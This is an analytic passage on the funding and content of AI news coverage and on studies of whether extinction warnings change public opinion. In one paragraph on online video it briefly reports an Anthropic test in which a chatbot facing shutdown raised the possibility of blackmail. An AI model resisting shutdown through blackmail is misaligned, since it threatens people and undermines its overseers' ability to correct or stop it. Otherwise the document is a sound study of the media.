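In October 2025 Tarbell's fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI was using legal tactics against nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI, then in a court battle with Elon Musk, had sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups in the story. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Nathan Calvin, the chief lawyer at the nonprofit Encode, had received one subpoena for his organisation and another for himself. Calvin called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

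OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, helped to fund Tarbell, which had paid the reporter. NBC then quietly added a disclosure of the connection to the article. Tani, Semafor's media editor, revealed the complaint on 7 December 2025. OpenAI declined to comment to him. Crosson said it was "telling" that the company had tried to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings.

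OpenAI was right that NBC should have printed the disclosure from the start. But Tani describes no complaint about the facts, and the story did not depend on one reporter's word. Calvin had described his subpoenas in public, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* cites a San Francisco Standard report that other critics had also received subpoenas. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's leaders seemed to suspect a conspiracy backed by Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

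Tarbell's links to early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, are more troubling than the Future of Life Institute's money, and OpenAI could have complained about them. The institute's $150,000 is under 1% of Tarbell's recorded funding, though the share was presumably larger before the 2026 grants. About 97% comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz's foundation, and both men invested early in Anthropic. A reader of an article critical of OpenAI might reasonably want to know that. However, Tani found that the fellows' work included stories critical of Anthropic and others favourable to AI.

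#### What the firewall covers

Crosson says Tarbell keeps its donors away from the fellows' journalism and never directs a newsroom's coverage, assignments or angles. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of Time, told Tani that the foundation was not involved in coverage decisions. Neither the Examiner nor Tani gave an example of a donor ordering, changing or stopping a story.

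This kind of firewall prevents interference but cannot make the choice of subject neutral, because Tarbell decides which applicants the newsrooms meet and which beat it will pay for. The Examiner pointed out that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow in September 2025 and announced large layoffs a month later. An editor who has lost reporters on other beats but has a free one on AI will probably publish more about AI, even if the funders never contact the editor.

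Tani thought many fellows had produced good work, but that editors might hesitate to use reporters paid by an outside organisation with a point of view when trust in the media was so low. He disclosed that Semafor had briefly employed a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing the fellow's work. He also asked a media ethics expert for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

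Tarbell has since started paying news organisations directly, through a $10 million fund that it plans to distribute by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grants were $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR, and $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team. The fund's priorities include investigations of AI companies and of lobbying, but also AI's potential benefits and its effect on jobs (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

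*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Tarbell's earlier reporting grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, while most of the new ones will be between $50,000 and $500,000. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer. But even with a firewall, a team that depends on a large grant has a reason to please the funder before the next application.

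### Money from AI companies

AI companies pay news organisations too. In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft started a $10 million programme with the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local journalism and owns The Philadelphia Inquirer. Nieman Lab reported that the cash would pay for an AI specialist at each of five local news organisations for two years. Five more organisations joined in May 2025, including ProPublica and the Boston Globe's parent company (Lenfest Institute, 2025). OpenAI has also twice funded the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local newsrooms.

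| Programme | Funder | Cash | Credits for the funder's products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenfest, 2024 | OpenAI | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Lenfest, 2024 | Microsoft | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Lenfest, September 2026 | OpenAI | $5 million | $5 million |
| American Journalism Project, 2023 | OpenAI | $5 million | $5 million |
| American Journalism Project, renewal | OpenAI | $5 million | $3 million |

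The figures from Nieman Lab, Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* and Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026) add up to $38 million, $20 million of it in cash. Tarbell's recorded income of $26 million is between the cash amount and the total, so donors who fear AI and companies that build it have put comparable sums into journalism, even before counting licensing deals.

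Lenfest's specialists mostly build tools, such as a chatbot that searches the Inquirer's archives or software that sorts tips from readers, while Tarbell's fellows write articles about AI. Company money is therefore less likely to affect what a particular article says, but it can leave a whole news organisation relying on a company that its reporters are supposed to investigate. Credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and they get newsrooms used to its products.

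AI companies pay some publishers to use their articles. OpenAI signed a licensing deal with Hearst in October 2024 covering more than 40 local newspapers, including the San Francisco Chronicle, which reports on OpenAI's home city. Nieman Lab did not report the price. Under a deal with Axios, OpenAI gets access to part of the Axios archive and helps pay for new local editions in cities such as Pittsburgh. The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital have the opposite interest, because they are suing OpenAI over copyright.

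Disclosure is uneven here as well. Axios ended its article on OpenAI's renewed grant by describing its own agreement with the company and saying it kept its editorial independence. The Washington Post mentioned its partnership with OpenAI in its story on AI safety groups and online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a version of that story with the Post's note but did not mention its own place in the Lenfest programme.

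Some funders of journalism also side with people who think extinction is a distraction. The Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit, gives reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's effects on their communities. Its 2026 announcement of nine new fellows, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, accused technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and of capturing the media through grants. Humanity AI, a group of foundations, has given the centre $500,000, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. It is therefore hard to describe grant-funded journalism about AI as favouring only one side.

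### Other ways to reach journalists

Most sources never pay journalists, but they can offer briefings that explain a subject, sometimes on condition that reporters don't quote them. The reporters learn about a difficult field for free, and the source gets to suggest which questions matter. Readers may never learn that the briefing took place.

A laboratory can also use an embargo, as the drafters of joint statements do, and let chosen reporters try a model or read a paper before its release. The reporters get time to test the laboratory's claims, but those who want early access again may hesitate to annoy the laboratory.

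An outlet given an exclusive has a reason to feature it prominently because nobody else has the story yet. OpenAI's executives gave Axios, which receives money from OpenAI, the news of their renewed grant to local journalism, and Axios broke the story in a friendly article. Tarbell also gave an outlet an exclusive when Crosson told Semafor about the $10 million fund before announcing it. Semafor's article was less friendly, and its opening sentence described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement.

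Some programmes train the people who cover AI, whereas media training usually prepares sources for interviews. At a Berkeley event in 2026 for the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make online videos, the former Anthropic engineer Jeffrey Ladish advised his audience to avoid technical terms such as "mesa-optimizers". He tells strangers in bars, "I think we might all die," and they usually want to hear more. The programme required 60% of its fellows' output to concern AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. The Pulitzer Center runs courses for reporters and editors that, according to its *AI Accountability Network*, aim to avoid "both hype and unnecessary alarmism".

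ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, gets far more views by paying creators who already have an audience than from its own YouTube channel. All the videos on its channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored of Hank Green's science programme, SciShow, got 1.8 million, though Green told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

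Online video also provides some of the best evidence that people exaggerate the alarm. Drew Spartz made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot, facing shutdown, raised the possibility of blackmail. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. No donor had to tell him to do this. Anyone who depends on clicks has the same incentive to exaggerate, including people who promise that AI will cure every disease.

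### Testing for bias

The Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. The articles also covered chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry and the energy that data centres use. Many of these are present harms, which counts against the theory that donors are buying coverage of extinction. The Examiner also did not compare the fellows with reporters on the same beat whom Tarbell didn't fund. Those reporters may well have covered the same topics, since safety and regulation were major AI stories in 2025.

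A fair test would compare funded and unfunded reporters who covered AI for the same outlet in the same months. People who did not know who had paid for each article would record its subject, tone and quoted sources. Even then, a difference might mean only that Tarbell had picked people who already worried about AI. Comparing each reporter's articles before and after the fellowship would help, as would following applicants who narrowly missed a place. Researchers could test the effect of company money by comparing a newspaper's coverage of OpenAI before and after the newspaper signed a deal with the company.

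Neither the Examiner, Semafor nor anyone they quoted cited a comparison of this kind. Tarbell's supporters offer testimonials instead. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell, wrote that its reporters had read the papers, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than the average journalist he dealt with. He is hardly neutral, but his claim complicates the comparison. If funded reporters wrote more about danger because they understood the research better, the unfunded coverage would be less accurate. Anyone making the comparison would therefore have to check both sets of articles against the original papers, as well as against each other.

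## What news coverage of AI contains and whom it quotes

People on every side of the argument about publicity make assumptions about what newspapers print. MIRI counts on reporters to pass on its warning, advocates of restraint expect them to caricature it, and critics of both the companies and the donors think extinction gets too much space. Content analysis, in which researchers code many articles by the same rules, can test these assumptions better than a few memorable headlines.

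### How researchers code the news

Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the 2009 Asilomar panel, later co-wrote *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), a study of AI coverage in the New York Times. Fast and Horvitz started with more than 3 million articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016 and extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which gave them just over 8,000. They chose paragraphs because people labelling a whole article often miss the relevant passage, while a single sentence may not show what a pronoun like "it" refers to.

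Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each paragraph. They rated on five-point scales how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked any hopes or fears it expressed, choosing from a list that included better healthcare and humans losing control. The researchers averaged the ratings and discarded paragraphs that had little to do with AI.

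If coders disagree, the results depend on who did the reading. The workers agreed 97% of the time about whether a paragraph concerned AI, but only 70% about whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Two people guessing between two options would agree about half the time, so the tone ratings are fairly unreliable. Many researchers prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance.

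Fast and Horvitz also had to decide how many workers must mark a fear in a paragraph before it counted. They tested this on paragraphs about military uses of AI. Requiring two votes gave no false positives but missed 41% of the genuine cases. Requiring only one missed none that any worker had noticed, but about a fifth of the paragraphs counted were wrong. They chose one vote because many of the fears were rare, so their counts of those fears are probably a little high.

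Over the three decades, the newspaper published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones. Coverage was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. By 2016, AI's share of all the newspaper's articles was more than four times its 2009 share, according to HackerNoon's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a post about the study. Fast and Horvitz did not know why coverage rose, but they noted that the rise followed advances in neural networks and the newspaper's front-page story about Horvitz's panel. Fear of losing control more than tripled as a share of AI articles after the 1980s, though it came up only 231 times in thirty years.

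A study's search terms can affect its results as much as how it codes the articles. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to name each article's three main topics, and kept the 8,924 articles in which AI was one of them. The rest, more than four-fifths of the total, mentioned AI only in passing or not at all.

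A search for "superintelligence" instead of a broader term would return few articles about new phones or cheating at school, so extinction would seem to dominate the news. It would also miss some articles about extinction, since the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement doesn't contain the word "superintelligence". A narrow search is useful for studying how reporters describe superintelligence, but measuring how often they mention it requires a broad search followed by a good filter.

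### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

The most detailed figures come from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by three researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Amsterdam. They used GDELT, a database of online news, to find 1.2 million links to English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms related to AI. They removed company blogs and other sites not on a list of national news outlets, then outlets without a usable rating of political leaning.

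They could retrieve only about a quarter of the 163,314 remaining links, mostly because of paywalls and dead pages. The final sample was 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries across Asia, Africa, Europe, the Middle East, North America and Oceania. It has nothing from Latin America and presumably underrepresents newspapers that charge for access.

GPT-4o then picked out 32,439 articles that described some effect of AI and summarised any harmful effects. It found at least one harm in 16,312 of them, about half, and none in the rest.

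Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into types of risk and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97. GPT-4o did much worse on the same summaries, choosing a plainly irrelevant category in about 15% of cases. The researchers therefore reported only the six broad categories in which it identified at least 70% of the cases the humans had found.

| Risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of all AI articles |
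|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, poor body image | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, material that harms children | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

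The shares of articles reporting harm add up to more than 100% because an article can report several harms. The last column gives the same counts as a share of all 42,853 articles.

About one in 36 AI articles mentioned an existential risk. Even fewer must have been mainly about one, since a single sentence was enough for an article to count. A column that quoted a warning to mock it could also have been counted. The figure could also be too low, because the model may have missed up to 30% of the cases and the researchers classified chatbots' help with biological weapons as content safety rather than existential risk. Even if the true share were twice as high, it would be under 6%.

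*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, covered the same months in six countries but sorted the harms using categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published lists of AI risks. Among American articles that reported harm, 20.0% fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", whereas the existential share for North America in the first study was 6.7%. Most of the gap is due to the coding, because the MIT category includes both extinction and everyday failures, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Quoting the 20% as the share of coverage about AI "safety" would therefore greatly overstate how much concerned extinction.

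These numbers are evidence against the belief that extinction stories crowd out other coverage of AI. Jobs alone probably got more attention than extinction, since economic risks of all kinds appeared in about a quarter of the articles reporting harm. But extinction's share is an average over 34 months, and it may have been many times higher in the week of the pause letter. The method also gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a short item near the bottom of a website. Both samples end before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, so the figures can't show how much of the news in 2026 was about extinction.

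### Differences between left and right

The team compared outlets' politics using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. Worldwide, outlets rated right-biased mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 6.8% for left-biased outlets. Right-biased outlets mentioned environmental damage less often, in 0.7% of articles compared with 2.4%. Outlets in the "least biased" group reported fewer risks of nearly every kind.

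Right-biased outlets in Oceania had the study's highest share of articles mentioning existential risk, at 23.1%. This probably means very little, because the sample may have been as small as 13 articles. Three of 13 is 23.1%, and 8 of 13 is 61.5%, the share of these outlets' articles that mentioned societal risks. Across all outlets in a region, the existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa.

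In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues looked more closely at 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets. Right-biased outlets reported discrimination or toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-biased outlets. The two groups were worried about different people. Right-biased outlets complained that chatbots were skewed against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and on police who wrongly arrested a woman eight months pregnant after a facial recognition error.

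Coverage of unsafe AI differed in a similar way. The researchers' examples from right-biased outlets concern AI that could annihilate humanity or escape its control, while those from left-biased outlets concern unreliable, poorly guarded systems. The examples are illustrations, and the researchers did not count how common each kind was. Still, the examples fit the worldwide figures, in which right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often.

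Whether a study detects political differences in AI coverage depends partly on how much of each article it examines. According to Allaham and colleagues' summary, Roe and Perkins looked only at British headlines from early 2023 and found no strong political divide. A headline about "AI bias" would look much the same in left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

But the gap between 9.1% and 6.8% is small, which fits the mixed politics of the people who endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

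### Whom reporters quote

In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry accounted for 33% of sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

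The institute's announcement describes the 33% as a share of articles, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers and the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* both describe it as a share of "unique sources". The second description is more likely to be right. If "unique sources" means that the researchers counted each person once, the figure understates the influence of anyone whom journalists quote constantly.

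In a follow-up study, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions. More than half of the academics were never mentioned. The ten most cited by other scholars received only 7.5% of the mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United States.

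A job in industry predicted press attention far better than academic standing did. The 16% of scholars with ties to companies received 65% of the mentions. Companies have large press offices, and one British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Reporters on tight deadlines also go back to people who answer quickly and speak well, and some reuse quotations from other outlets, so a researcher who appears once is likely to appear again. Brennen and colleagues acknowledge that press attention could also lead to industry jobs, if companies hire academics who are already famous.

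AI coverage is also concentrated among a few reporters. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* describes a study by Nguyen and Hekman of 3,098 articles that four British and American outlets published over 11 years. Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of them. A source who persuaded a handful of such prolific reporters could therefore influence a good deal of what the public read.

These figures support the suspicion that companies steer the coverage, but in 2018 they seem to have steered it mostly towards new products. A study that sorts sources only by employer cannot distinguish a sales pitch from a warning. Geoffrey Hinton would have counted as an industry source until he left Google in 2023, and so would the chief executives who signed the extinction statement. Such a study also cannot test whether donors have given people worried about extinction too much prominence, because that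 would require coding each source's opinions and funding.

More recent work does connect sources with tone. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three trained graduate students code 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. The articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers, perhaps because nobody else was there to contradict them. Journalists may also look for a second opinion only when something seems wrong, in which case the bad news would be the reason for the extra source.

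After OpenAI released ChatGPT, media discussion of AI centred more on experts and political leaders, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. Industry may still have led the discussion, since many of the experts may have worked for AI companies.

### Has the tone darkened?

Researchers who have counted articles all found that coverage grew enormously, but they date the growth differently. Fast and Horvitz found that the New York Times' coverage began to rise sharply in 2009, while Vicsek and colleagues found very little in the same newspaper and its two rivals until about 2016. The results probably differ because Fast and Horvitz counted any article with a relevant paragraph, whereas Vicsek and colleagues counted only articles that a news database listed as having AI as a main subject. Journalists apparently mentioned AI in passing for some years before they wrote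 many articles about it. Coverage in the three newspapers peaked in 2019, declined, then surged in 2023.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* reports a tenfold rise in AI coverage in the six months after the chatbot's release. The study uses 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the Daily Mail, Fox News and the Times of India. The true rise may have been smaller, because one of the three search terms was "ChatGPT", which could not have found anything before November 2022. The researchers also note that Google, which they used for the searches, may favour recent pages. Coverage clearly did surge, though, and this affects how to read the small share of articles about extinction. If that share stays the same while total coverage grows tenfold, the number of articles about extinction also grows tenfold.

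The same researchers note in their review of earlier work that most studies of coverage before ChatGPT describe that coverage as positive overall. Their own finding, that warning words became more common after ChatGPT's release, has some support from a separate study of newspaper headlines by Sanguinetti and Palomo. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports that this study also found a more negative tone after the release. Coverage therefore seems to have become more negative in late 2022 and 2023, at least in popular outlets and in headlines.

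Two results don't fit this account very well. Vicsek and colleagues write that the three elite American newspapers were already cautious in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They also mention a 2023 preprint that argues positive coverage still dominated after the release.

The elite newspapers may seem cautious partly because of how their articles were coded. Vicsek's coders read whole articles and recorded a cost even if the writer presented it only as a possibility, unless the writer called it unlikely, so an enthusiastic article with one worried paragraph counted as including a cost. Fast and Horvitz's workers judged the general attitude of a paragraph towards AI's future. The samples also differ, since the British articles of 2018 included many product announcements, and Vicsek's came from newspapers that can afford specialist reporters.

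The 2023 preprint is easier to reconcile with the others. Coverage that starts out very positive can become more negative and still be positive overall. Enthusiasm and alarm can also grow together, as they did in Wired magazine, according to a study that Brauner and colleagues mention.

Piper and Pearman compared 8,924 articles about AI, published from January 2022 to September 2024, with 4,000 others that their search had returned but that were not really about AI. They estimated that 33% of American and Canadian articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. But the American and Canadian articles about AI were negative less often than the other articles from those two countries, 41% of which were negative.

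Piper and Pearman also had two language models state the moral of each article and summarise it in keywords. North American articles were 15 points more likely than the rest to carry a cautionary moral, such as one about risk, harm or the need for regulation. The gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers adjusted for how negative the articles were.

That adjustment may go too far, because articles that urge caution usually sound negative for that reason, so removing the negativity also removes some of the caution. The two models also agreed only weakly to moderately on which keywords were most common, although human readers judged most of the keywords relevant. The simpler comparison with other news is more persuasive. Whatever makes North American journalism gloomy also affects stories unrelated to AI, so neither AI companies nor donors who fear extinction can be the main cause. Their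 money could still have made AI coverage more negative than it would otherwise have been, but that coverage was less negative than the other articles.

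## Whether talks, articles and videos change people's minds

Counting articles doesn't measure how they affect readers. Few researchers have tested how warnings about extinction affect people, and several of those researchers want the public to worry more. In their studies, most people don't change their estimate of the risk, and those who do usually become more worried. Hardly anyone has checked whether the change lasts.

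### An evening at Harvard

About 180 people attended Soares's talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to make safe than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

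Attendees answered an anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoint of each range. The first survey was completed by 129 people and the second by 113, and 89 people could be matched across the two.

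Among those 89, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 did not move. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but a median calculated this way can only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% before the talk to 65% afterwards, a net gain of about seven people.

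The share of attendees who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate also rose from 17% to 28%, and people who raised their estimate tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It may be, but listeners swayed only by the speaker's skill would also feel more confident.

### What 3,734 to one means

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same results would be under two explanations. This one uses only the 35 people who changed their answer. Under one explanation, each of them had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, which is exactly the proportion who did. Under the other, each was as likely to move down as up, like a tossed coin. Dividing the first probability by the second gives:

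(29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 ÷ 0.5^35 ≈ 3,734

The calculation is correct, but it overstates the evidence for the first explanation, because the researchers took the figure of 29 in 35 from the results it was supposed to predict. The same method gives a ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of a downward shift from just two self-described experts who both lowered their estimates, even though two tosses of a fair coin match half the time. A stricter method gives equal weight to every probability, from 0 to 100%, that a person would raise their estimate. This lowers the ratio to about 588 to 1, which is still strong evidence that something led people to raise their estimates.

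The ratio cannot show what that something was. If a few listeners raised their estimates to please Soares, who later co-wrote the study, the formula counts those rises like any others, though the survey's anonymity probably made this less common. The formula also doesn't account for how long a change lasted, so a person who was alarmed that evening but calm by the weekend counts as much as someone whose view changed permanently. It also leaves out the 54 people whose estimates did not change.

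### Newcomers and experts

The most interesting result concerns how much people already knew about the argument.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

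One other person, who had heard nothing about the subject, also raised their estimate. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why newcomers moved further. People who knew the subject had probably heard the ideas before. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and an hour of strange ideas may have convinced some people that they had known less than they thought. Ten experts are also too few to show that experts in general would become less worried.

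Knowing about AI does not seem to make people more or less worried to begin with. In *Study Report*, Travis M.'s survey of 403 Americans in October 2025, people's ratings of their own knowledge did not predict their concern. At Harvard, too, familiarity was unrelated to people's estimates before the talk and mattered only for how much the talk changed them.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each a short passage to read. Three passages were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was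 small enough to be due to chance, and participants reacted similarly to very different passages.

Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Still, many of these specialists were new to the argument. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", an idea close to the drives that Omohundro described at the 2007 Summit, or knew only the name. If unfamiliarity alone made people persuadable, their views should have shifted. Five minutes of reading may be too little to change their minds, or people who build these systems may trust their own experience more than an essay. One participant objected that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph.

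### News items in 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing the public, ran some of the earliest tests. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, it surveyed 500 American and Dutch people in groups of 50, and each group read an article or watched a video. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

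A second round in April 2023 tested seven news items on 350 Americans. Yudkowsky's article in Time raised the mean estimate most, by 11 points. Interviews on CNN and CNBC raised it by about 9, an item from The Economist and a Fox News video by about 8, and a Fox News article and another Time article by about 4.

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade people better. More than 80% of participants trusted the Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time to some degree, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the two Time articles appeared under the same name, and one raised estimates almost three times as much as the other. What the articles said must have mattered as well, or else groups of 50 are too small to compare. (The weaker of the two was co-written by Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, so the organisation can hardly have rigged the test in its own favour.)

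The Observatory's other measure is less convincing. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction, before and after seeing the item, and were counted as more aware if AI entered the list or moved up it. By this measure, awareness rose in 52% of those given the Economist item and 48% of those given the CNN interview, a difference of two people. Someone who has just spent ten minutes on AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked to name a cause of extinction, so the measure may reflect what participants remembered more than what they believed. Neither round had a control group.

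Public awareness of AI risk has also grown since then. In the first round, 6.9% of participants named AI before seeing anything, and in the second 12.3% did. By 2026 the figure for Americans was 34%, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. If people new to the idea are the easiest to persuade, the 2023 articles would probably persuade fewer people today.

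### Arguments with and without a reply

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans to see which arguments for AI risk people found persuasive. Its write-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes the results as "very confusing". In the main poll, 500 people each estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. Twenty per cent raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

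One of the eleven messages was a dummy that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates, but they rated it the third most compelling. Asking the public which message sounds convincing may therefore be a poor way to choose one.

In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. At Harvard, Kestin also put objections to Soares, but the audience still became more worried, perhaps because Soares could answer them in person. A newspaper article that ends with a sceptic's quotation may affect readers more like the earlier AI Impacts round did. If so, campaigners who count the articles that mention their warning may be counting some that reassured readers.

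### Fear, messengers and a real incident

The best-designed test of tone is an Oxford master's dissertation by a student who posted the results online as Johanna. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One read a frightening article about AI risk, one read a hopeful article that stressed what people were doing about it, one read a mixture, and the control group read none of them.

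The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated extinction risk from AI as "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one did so by slightly more, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work, and they found the article more credible.

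Lightspeed Grants helped pay for the study. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the writing could explain part of the difference.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, for instance by saying that a model "thinks". Among 718 people in four groups, such language made little or no difference. To check that reading could change anyone's mind at all, the researchers gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet containing excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's research on models that behave like disloyal employees.

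The packet made readers think worse of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor for this change was 147,324, meaning that the answers were that many times more probable if views had shifted than if they had not. This number measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the shift. Readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but some of that change may come from differences between the questions asked before and after. For example, the researchers first asked how well testing could prevent hacking, and later how well it could prevent false statements. The results on loss of human control, the survey topic closest to extinction risk, were inconclusive.

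It is still unclear who should deliver warnings about advanced AI. Among the arguments that AI Impacts tested, an appeal to expert opinion did worst. One reader of the results suggested that the argument may have reassured many respondents, because it said that experts believe, for example, that there is a 5% chance of extinction, while respondents' own initial estimates averaged 24%.

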